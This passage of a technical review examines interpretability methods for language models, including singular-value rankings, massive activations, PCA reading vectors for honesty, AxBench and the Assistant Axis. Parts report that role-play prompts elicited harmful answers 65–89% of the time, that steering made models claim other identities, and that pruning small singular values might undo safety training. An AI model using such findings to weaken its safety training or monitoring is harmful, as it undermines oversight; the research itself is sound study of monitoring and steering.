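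They report that the method identifies the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and that it stays faithful to the original weights. The speedup is plausible because an SVD needs no training. But neither advantage is specific to singular vectors. Every matrix, even a random one, has detector-effector units in this sense, and a rotated split is just as exact and almost as fast to compute. The speed also doesn't show whether the units are as informative as the directions in a trained dictionary.

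An MLP also applies a nonlinearity between its two matrices. A unit of the input matrix detects a pattern in the residual stream and writes a pattern across neurons. A unit of the output matrix detects a pattern across neurons after the nonlinearity, so no single unit describes the whole path through the MLP.

The standard measure of an output-matrix unit's direct contribution to a token's logit is the product of the singular value, the detector's response, and the token's score on the effector's word list. This is the same kind of product as for the fire vector, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

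In the IOI circuit, inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend. A measure of direct contributions to the logits omits this effect, so it could rank an essential direction near the bottom. It could also underrate an early MLP direction that later layers use.

Large direct effects can also be misleading. In one of Franco and Crovella's tests, removing signals from the input to name mover 9.6 lowered its attention scores, as expected, but the model's performance on the task improved. Other heads can compensate for a loss. For example, some of the circuit's name movers become more active when the main ones fail. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to remove the direction and rerun all the later layers.

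## Whether a large singular value marks an important direction

Every weighted loading score with a positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to components with large singular values. For recorded activations, a large singular value means that real inputs produce a lot of variation along the component. For a weight matrix, it means only that the layer would amplify a signal along that direction if one arrived. If the layer's inputs have covariance matrix $S$, its output along $u_k$ has variance

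$$\sigma_k^2\; v_k^\top S\, v_k.$$

A direction with a singular value of 0.5 and an input variance of 100 produces an output variance of 25, while one with a singular value of 1.5 and an input variance of 1 produces only 2.25. A direction's importance also depends on what later layers do with the output, so it takes experiments to find out how well the size of a weight or singular value predicts importance.

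### The spectrum of a random matrix

Even a matrix of random numbers has some singular values that are much larger than others. Suppose an $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. When the matrix is large, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has the density

$$p(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi s^2 m\,\nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s\sqrt{n}\,\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\Big),$$

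between the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and is zero outside them.

For example, the first MLP matrix in each layer of BERT is 768 by 3,072, so $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.5$ and the upper edge is three times the lower one. Before training, a score with $\alpha = 2$ would give some directions nine times the weight of others, although all of them are random. The 768 singular values are also so close together that a small change to the matrix would mix their singular vectors.

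In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used this law as a null hypothesis for the trained weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Because networks start from random weights, singular values outside the law's edges are a sign of learning. The query, key and value matrices had many values above the upper edge, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the random law. In Pythia, value matrices near the output had more and larger outliers than those near the input.

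Some MLP matrices also had singular values below the lower edge. This can happen only if the matrix isn't square, because the lower edge of a square matrix is zero. In a non-square matrix, every singular value starts clearly above zero, so training can store information by lowering one as well as by raising it.

To check whether the outliers reflect the data, Staats and colleagues compared each right singular vector $v_k$ with the principal components $f_j$ of the layer's input activations, and recorded the largest dot product:

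$$O_k = \max_j\, v_k^\top f_j.$$

In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values scored above 0.5, while those in between scored much lower. A random vector in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.12. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the vectors with large singular values began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 updates, and those with the smallest values began to align only later.

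The measure counts a match with any principal component, even one with almost no variance. A high score therefore shows that the matrix and the activations share an axis, but not that the activations vary much along it. Reporting the variance of each matched component would fix this. If a direction with a small singular value matches a high-variance component, the layer may have learned to weaken a strong signal without blocking it.

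### Removing large and small singular values

Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most harm in every type of matrix, so singular values are a useful guide to importance. In the query, key and value matrices, the harm shrank steadily from the largest values to the smallest. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing the groups in the middle. This is strong evidence against a strict ranking by size, because removing the smallest tenth changes the weights least. The usual objection, that larger changes do more damage, can't explain this result.

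A second experiment fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

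Staats and colleagues infer that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, and that deleting them from a model trained to behave safely could undo that training. The comparison doesn't establish the first point, because only a model that loses directions before fine-tuning has a chance to learn to do without them. Pythia's small singular values also mattered without any fine-tuning. The worry about safety training is reasonable, but BoolQ doesn't test safe behaviour. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a student project on a smaller version of BERT, found that the effect was strong early in fine-tuning and faded as training continued.

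A layer whose singular values follow the random law isn't necessarily safe to prune. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then set singular values in those two layers to zero until 80% of their sum was gone. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50% in the normal network, and from 46% to chance in the other. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the rest of the network depended on them, and the information it used was spread over too many directions for a small group to carry. Ranking by singular value seems to work best where training has produced clear outliers.

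A direction's importance also depends on which behaviour is being measured. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) applies the SVD to the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, discarding the components of this change with the smallest singular values lowered accuracy on four classification tasks by less than two percentage points. But it also reduced the models' reliance on misleading shortcuts, in one case by a factor of five.

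### Whole matrices and blocks of columns

If a few directions dominate what a layer writes on real text, its largest singular values ought to find them. Manvi and Tajreen measured this in Gemma-2-2B. For a layer's output $\Delta h$ and a write direction $u$, they computed

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u^\top \Delta h)^2}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2}\right]$$

over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and subtracted the same quantity for a random direction. The result is the average share of the output's squared length, or energy, that lies along $u$, above the random baseline.

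They took the leading singular vectors of the whole matrix and compared them with those of separate blocks, typically 512 columns wide. They also tested the columns with the largest norms. In the second MLP matrix, each column holds one neuron's outgoing weights, so its largest-norm columns belong to the neurons that would rank first by the weighted loading score with $\alpha = 2$ over all components. The table gives the average for each set of directions.

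| Layer | Output | Whole matrix | Blocks | Largest columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MLP | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.006 |
| 12 | MLP | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.018 |
| 18 | MLP | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.001 |
| 25 | MLP | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 12 | Attention | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.005 |
| 25 | Attention | 0.055 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly and that blocks recover directions with more energy. But their comparison puts the whole-matrix vectors at a disadvantage. By default, the method selects 36 directions for an MLP matrix. The whole-matrix directions are orthogonal, so their shares of the energy add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/36, or 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so several of them can capture the same energy. At layer 12, the 36 block directions have a combined share of more than 4, so they must overlap heavily.

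The whole-matrix result looks rather good. Its 36 orthogonal directions each hold 0.015 of the output's energy on average, so together they hold about 55% of it in 1.6% of the available dimensions. For the attention output at layer 12, eight directions hold about 72%. A fairer comparison would measure the energy within the space each set of directions spans.

The energy formula also doesn't subtract the output's mean, so a direction along which the layer always writes the same large value would score highly even if it carried no information about the text. The columns with the largest norms have low scores, which suggests that ranking neurons by column norm may be misleading. However, a neuron may matter even when little of the layer's total output lies along its column.

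Manvi and Tajreen's steering check, which compared the effects of block directions with their word lists, gives little evidence about whether large singular values matter. Almost any direction should do well on this check in the final layer, because few later steps can interfere. Manvi and Tajreen also don't report the same check for whole-matrix or random directions.

The study's main result is that all 182 combinations of layer and matrix passed, but the test was lenient. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering check, as was an overlap of 0.05 between the top-20 token lists, or about two shared tokens. The steering check didn't count in the first six layers and didn't apply to five of the seven matrices in each layer. The software also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. The study is a preprint from one small company, Aquin Labs, and covers one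 model.

Two kinds of matrix failed the test until Manvi and Tajreen adjusted the raw weights to account for typical activations. One was an MLP matrix whose outputs the network multiplies by a second set of values, called gates. They scaled each row of this matrix by its average gate value. Without this scaling, a direction can have a large singular value even if the gates are close to zero whenever it is active.

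### Large weights in image classifiers

Removing neurons in order of their total squared weight would directly test the all-component score with $\alpha = 2$. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test, but it uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, one connection between two units. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about the score, since a neuron's total can be large because of a few strong connections or many moderate ones.

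They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. In one experiment they set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth of this ranking were also in the top tenth by absolute size. The overlap would be 10% if the rankings were unrelated, so size predicted a weight's effect on accuracy better than chance, but still poorly.

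Noise probably lowers the overlap. The test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, most of which will alter the answer for few images or none. Many weights must therefore tie in the ranking by accuracy, which makes their order arbitrary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is worse in the larger networks.

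A second experiment changed all the weights in one tenth of the size ranking at once. Adding the same constant to every weight is the fairest version of this test, because multiplying the weights changes the large ones more.

| Network and data | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.9 | 17.6 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
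| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.2 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

These figures are almost certainly shares of a total effect, not losses of accuracy in percentage points as Chen and colleagues describe them. In 15 of the 16 rows they publish, the ten groups and the random baseline add up to 100. The comparison within each row still holds. Large weights were three to nine times as sensitive as random ones, which supports using size as a rough guide.

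In the third experiment, the researchers set weights to zero and held them there while retraining the rest of the network for 20 epochs. Without the largest tenth of their weights, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. When the researchers divided this tenth more finely, they found that removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights caused the permanent damage. The networks recovered almost completely after losing other bands.

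Batch normalisation may explain this result more simply than the idea that a tiny set of weights holds a network together. ResNets use batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor. These factors are usually much larger than the filter weights, and they make up about 0.04% of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 0.11% in ResNet-50. Setting one to zero and freezing it replaces a whole channel with a constant. Chen and colleagues define weights as the entries of filters and exclude biases, but they don't mention the scale factors when they describe the ranking. If the ranking includes them, the result shows that deleting whole channels is harmful and provides little evidence about large connections. LeNet-5 has no batch normalisation, and its accuracy stayed above chance. Repeating the experiment on filter weights alone, ranked within each layer, would show whether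 the scale factors explain the result.

### Bilinear layers

Size is a better guide when a layer's structure lets an analyst include the output exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers that replace the usual nonlinearity with a product:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the $a$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, the output along a chosen direction $u$ is

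$$u^\top g(x) = \sum_a u_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

The matrix $Q$ is the symmetric part of $\sum_a u_a w_a v_a^\top$, and $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The decomposition is exact, and the eigenvectors contribute to the output without interacting. The analyst still has to supply $u$. Like singular values, the eigenvalues don't measure how active each direction is on real inputs.

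Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one such layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the output for each digit as $u$. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits when projected back to pixels. They trained five networks of each size and compared the leading eigenvectors, whose average cosine similarity was 0.8–0.9 depending on size and generally higher for larger networks. Retraining the network makes this a demanding stability test, and comparing the eigenvectors in pixel space avoids the problem of matching neurons. A comparison with the average image of each digit would show how much of the agreement comes from the data alone.

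A truncation test also supported the ranking. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, out of as many as 512, lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Unlike Pythia's MLP matrices, these layers had no important directions near the bottom of the ranking.

To test causation, the researchers used the leading eigenvectors to construct patterns that should make the network classify an image as a particular digit. Adding these patterns to images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, which is a good control because shuffling keeps the change the same size. The network also misclassified more images as the intended digit.

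Ranking by size worked as it should in another network, where the right answer was known. The network had learned to recognise images that resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The decomposition produced one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector reproduced the target 1. Two much smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as output directions in three bilinear transformers. On inputs where a feature was active, the leading eigenvector alone predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These results show that a few directions determine a feature's value, but the study doesn't report removing those directions to see whether the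 model's predictions change.

One example, which they say they picked by hand, is a feature that becomes active when "not" precedes a negative word. Its two outstanding eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A nearly equal pair with opposite signs is what the algebra predicts for a feature that requires two inputs at once. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors for negation and negative sentiment, then

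$$(a^\top x)(b^\top x) = \tfrac12\left(\frac{(a+b)^\top x}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{(a-b)^\top x}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

If only negation or only sentiment is present, the terms from the two eigenvectors cancel. The ranking correctly puts both eigenvectors first, but each mixes negation with sentiment, so an analyst who looked only at the top one would misread the feature. Pearce and colleagues also warn that orthogonality may make eigenvectors hard to interpret when many of them matter.

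Most current language models use gated layers that apply a nonlinearity to one of the two factors, so the decomposition isn't exact for them. Pearce and colleagues propose replacing these layers with bilinear ones, which performed slightly worse for the same amount of training data.

### Large weights with little effect

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show how training can leave a model with large weights that have no useful function. At Anthropic, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough that they could measure the effects of its connections on hundreds of millions of tokens.

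The paper studies virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the dot product of the vector that the input token writes to the residual stream and the vector that reads out the output token. The model has 4,096 tokens, and so about 16.8 million of these weights, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions. Two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total determine all the weights, so training can't set each one separately. Strengthening a useful weight also changes others, and some become large by accident. The paper calls these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful.

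The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight stays large because it rarely affects a prediction. "IN" appears almost only in capitalised text, where other parts of the network already make "utions" very unlikely.

To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues estimate how far each weight moves the model's predictions on real text. They call this its effectiveness:

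$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ holds the model's probabilities for the next token. If a weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, the variance is about 0.000025. If it adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3, the variance is 0.21, more than 8,000 times as large. Like the scores built from gradients, effectiveness therefore depends on the output as well as on the weight.

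The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the token's most effective weights. Sorting by effectiveness instead puts plausible continuations in capitals at the top. A separate measurement of how the model's loss changes when a weight is removed confirms that the weight to "utions" is harmful whenever it has any effect.

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same numbers of weights in order of size raised the loss far more. Few of the neuron studies compared rankings at equal numbers of removals in this way.

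Size was sometimes a useful guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights led to the expected tokens, and most of those weights helped the model. Effectiveness was an imperfect guide too, because useful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of its range.

Large weights can also cancel out. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. A second path through attention supplies almost exactly the opposite signal, so the two sum to a nearly constant value. An analyst who ranked the inputs by weight would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The weights that matter are smaller and mostly negative, and they make it harder for other whitespace characters to activate the feature.

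Turner and colleagues did not rank singular vectors, and their figures may not carry over to models larger than the tiny one they used. But a singular value, like a virtual weight, does not reflect which inputs occur or what other paths contribute. Their measure would also work for singular directions. One could estimate how much each direction changes the model's predictions on real text, then compare pruning by that estimate with pruning by singular value.

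## Principal components of language model activations

Principal components of recorded activations reflect which inputs the model received, but a few coordinates of a language model's residual stream, or even a few tokens, can account for most of the variance. Researchers therefore often apply PCA to activations chosen to differ in one respect, such as honesty, and use the first component to monitor or steer the model.

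### Coordinates that dominate similarity

A common way to compare two activation vectors is their cosine similarity, which is a sum over coordinates:

$$\cos(h,h') = \sum_j \frac{h_j h'_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed each coordinate's share of this sum for four early transformers with 768 coordinates each (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), using random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity, and in layer 11 of XLNet a single one accounted for 99.6%. These dominant coordinates also largely determined which tokens looked alike. After removing one coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones.

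A coordinate can dominate because its mean is far from zero or because it varies a lot. PCA subtracts the mean, but an SVD of the raw activations does not, and the matrix it decomposes is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i h_i h_i^\top \approx S + \bar h\,\bar h^\top.$$

In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squared mean of that coordinate is 32,400, compared with about 460 for the other 767 coordinates combined. Without centring, the first singular vector would therefore point almost exactly along this coordinate, even if its value never changed.

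Timkey and van Schijndel compared word similarities in language models' activations with human similarity ratings. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also have exceptionally high variance. Standardising every coordinate worked best overall. Subtracting the mean and removing the first seven principal components generally helped too, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component gave better results, so the next six probably contained information about meaning.

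The researchers then set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect. The highest-variance coordinates mainly distinguished full stops and the first token from all other tokens. A ranking by loadings on raw activations would put such coordinates near the top.

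### Massive activations

Other large values are essential. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that two coordinates in Llama 2-7B take huge values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median absolute value is 0.2. These values appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Other models have the same pattern in different coordinates.

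Sun and colleagues changed only these values, in the layer where they first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Massive activations | Llama 2-7B, perplexity | Llama 2-7B, accuracy | Llama 2-13B, perplexity | Llama 2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
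| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The model evidently depends on the massive values being present but not on their small variations, so they work like the fixed vector $b$ in a layer. Later layers attend heavily to the tokens that have these values. In the 2018 experiments on image classifiers, by contrast, setting a neuron to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero. The two ablations test different things because zeroing also removes a constant that the rest of the network may depend on.

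As a rough calculation, suppose that only the first token in a text of 4,096 tokens has such values. The larger coordinate is about 2,557 at that token and near zero at the rest, so its variance is about 1,600. The other is about −1,507 at the same token. Because the two change together, PCA combines them into one component, with loadings of 0.86 and −0.51 and a variance of about 2,150. The remaining 4,094 coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their total variance is about 1,000. A single token would therefore produce a first component with two thirds of the variance, and its two top-ranked neurons would indicate only where the text begins. The first component of Pythia-1.4B, which tracks the length of the activation vector, may have a similar origin.

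This also complicates ablation. The larger coordinate's mean over all 4,096 tokens is only 0.6, so replacing the first component with its overall mean would almost set it to zero and would probably ruin the model. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the model relies on variation along the component. Sun and colleagues instead used the mean at the positions where the massive values occur.

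Standardising reduces the problem but shrinks the larger coordinate's variation at ordinary tokens too much. The coordinate's standard deviation would be about 40, almost all of it due to one token. Dividing by 40 would reduce the variation at the other tokens to about 0.01, so PCA would ignore any information the coordinate carries there. Leaving out the tokens with massive activations before computing the covariance matrix avoids both problems.

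Newer models have massive activations too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cites reports that values in Gemma 3 exceeded the range of float16, a 16-bit number format, and became infinite. Infinite values would make a covariance matrix impossible to compute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward layer. When that channel's value passes a threshold, the layer outputs massive activations. Ranking the output coordinates by their loadings would show where the massive values appear, but not necessarily which channel triggers them.

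### Reading vectors from paired prompts

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) find a direction for a chosen concept by applying PCA to differences between activations. They call this method linear artificial tomography (LAT).

For truthfulness, they insert a question and an answer into a template that asks how truthful the answer is, and record the activation at the last token. They pair the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and scale each difference to unit length. The first principal component of these differences is the "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with a new answer's activation gives that answer's score. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The PCA needs no labels, but a few labelled examples determine the vector's sign and the best layer.

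For a behaviour such as honesty, the two prompts in a pair contain the same text, except that one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. Zou and colleagues report that pairs that differ only in the concept can give better results.

They tested the truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using three Llama 2 chat models from 2023. The answer to which the model gave the highest probability was correct 32% of the time on average. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised accuracy to 47%, and using the truthfulness vector raised it to 57–61%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. The vector's advantage was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model, where verbal ratings scored 50% and the vector scored 50–54%.

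Zou and colleagues treat such results as correlational and call for interventions to establish causation. They warn that a reading vector may be less effective for steering because it changes the activations in the same way for every input. A vector recomputed for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts worked considerably better.

### When the first component matches the difference of means

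If labels are available, a simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. For a yes-or-no label, this difference of means is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend over classifier weights. Sorting neurons by the size of their entries in this difference gives Antverg and Belinkov's probe-free ranking.

To compare it with a reading vector, let $d_i$ be the difference within matched pair $i$, always positive minus negative, before any scaling to unit length. The average of $d_i$ is the difference of means, $\delta$. If $\Sigma_d$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, then

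$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_i d_i^\top\big] = \delta\delta^\top + \Sigma_d.$$

Standard PCA software centres the data first. If every difference has the same orientation, centring subtracts the average contrast $\delta$ and leaves only $\Sigma_d$. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes little and PCA works on the whole sum.

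The first component is close to $\delta$ if the contrast dominates the other variation. Applying the bound of Yu and colleagues, with $\Sigma_d$ as the perturbation and $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ as the gap, gives

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert\Sigma_d\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The two directions also agree exactly, however small the contrast, if the differences vary equally in all directions, because $\Sigma_d$ then adds the same amount to each. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

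Random pairs are less useful than matched ones. For two independent activations $h$ and $h'$ from the same data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-h')(h-h')^\top\big] = 2S,$$

so, apart from the scaling to unit length, random pairing gives the same components as PCA on the original activations. The scaling still has some value because it prevents a few pairs with massive activations from dominating.

In a hypothetical example, true and false statements are equally common, and their activations differ by 2 units along one direction. The activations also vary with the statement's topic along an orthogonal direction, with a variance of 4. Nothing else varies. The two statements in a matched pair have similar topics, with a correlation of 0.9.

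| Data given to PCA | Variance along the contrast | Variance along the topic | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 1 | 4 | Topic |
| Differences of random pairs | 2 | 8 | Topic |
| Differences of matched pairs, signs alternating | 4 | 0.8 | Contrast |
| Differences of matched pairs, same orientation | 0 | 0.8 | Topic |
| True statements only | 0 | 4 | Topic |

With enough examples, the difference of means finds the contrast whether or not the statements are matched, because the average over topics is the same in both classes. If the true statements were more often about geography, the difference of means would partly point towards geography. In the rows where PCA finds the topic, more examples only make its estimate of the topic direction more precise.

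### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts per task, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it, and each method learned from 144 texts, half with the concept and half without.

The benchmark has two parts. In detection, a method scores new texts for a concept, including difficult texts that use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the method's direction modifies the model while it answers unrelated instructions. A language model then rates whether the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these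 ratings and runs from 0 to 2, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
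| SAE feature with matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The first component did much worse than the difference of means on both tasks. This is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues fitted PCA only to texts that contain the concept, as in the last row of the previous table. It could therefore find the concept only if the concept's strength varied a great deal among those texts. They report that adding texts without the concept made no significant difference, which fits the first row of that table, where the contrast is present but the topic still dominates.

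AxBench's version of LAT pairs activations at random, so it lacks both the matched prompts and the template used to ask the model about the concept. The activations also come from every token of the texts, including many that have little to do with the concept. AxBench is good evidence against using PCA on loosely related text, but it doesn't test the matched design that Zou and colleagues prefer. The signs of the components may also have lowered the average score. If the researchers didn't orient the components with labels, as Zou and colleagues do, some would point the wrong way and score below 0.5.

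The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered the model less than half as well. A probe's weights can include directions that only cancel noise, like the second channel in the example from Haufe and colleagues, and adding those directions to the activations affects the model in ways unrelated to the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, which brought their steering performance close to that of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench. Much of the weakness of SAEs in AxBench may therefore have come from how the features were chosen and described rather than from their directions. PCA might also benefit from such a procedure. AxBench used only the first component, but a researcher could use labels to search the first fifty for the one that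 best matches each concept.

### The Assistant Axis

PCA did much better in a study of the characters that chat models can play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role, averaged the activations over the rest, and applied PCA to the resulting 377–463 role vectors per model. (One character could have two vectors, for full and partial role-play.)

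This design removes much of the variation that caused problems in AxBench. All characters answer the same questions, so differences in topic largely cancel, as in matched pairs. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces the variation from individual words. Using only answer tokens excludes the first token of the text, where massive activations usually occur.

The first component ran from professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to bards, ghosts and tricksters. The model's default character, the helpful Assistant, was 3% of the range from the professional end. On the next nine components it was well inside the range.

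To compare a component between two models, Lu and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with each role vector in each model, then correlated the two sets of values across roles. They call these similarities loadings. Each loading describes a role rather than a neuron, so the comparison doesn't require matching neurons across models. For the first component, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 with Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero with Gemma.

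Some of this agreement may come from the text itself. A bard and a consultant use different words, so word counts alone would probably separate them. Applying PCA to the word counts of the same answers would show how much of the 0.92 correlation requires a language model.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That is far more than chance, but at 0.71, projecting either direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

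Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as a human with a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that asked the models to play malicious characters, which succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering. Steering the other way along the axis slightly increased harmful answers, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. Steering along the first component had similar effects in most of these tests.

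A second intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only when its projection on the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0).$$

In Qwen and Llama, capping along the difference of means at several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. This figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best of many settings on the same prompts. Capping along the first component was less effective in both models.

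The first component didn't match the axis in Llama 3.1 70B. It didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant didn't lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of means to find the axis in other models. The axis may still have been among Llama's leading components, either as the second component or mixed with another direction of similar variance. Measuring how much of the difference of means lies in the space spanned by the first few components would test this.

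## Principal components compared with sparse features and single neurons

PCA found a direction close to the Assistant Axis because the researchers designed their data so that one contrast dominated. In ordinary activations many features vary at once, and PCA can mix them in a single component even with unlimited data. Principal components may therefore be the wrong units to study, whichever score a researcher uses to rank them.

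### Two features 60 degrees apart

Suppose a layer represents two independent, equally strong features along unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are 60 degrees apart. If each feature's strength has variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is

$$S = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top.$$

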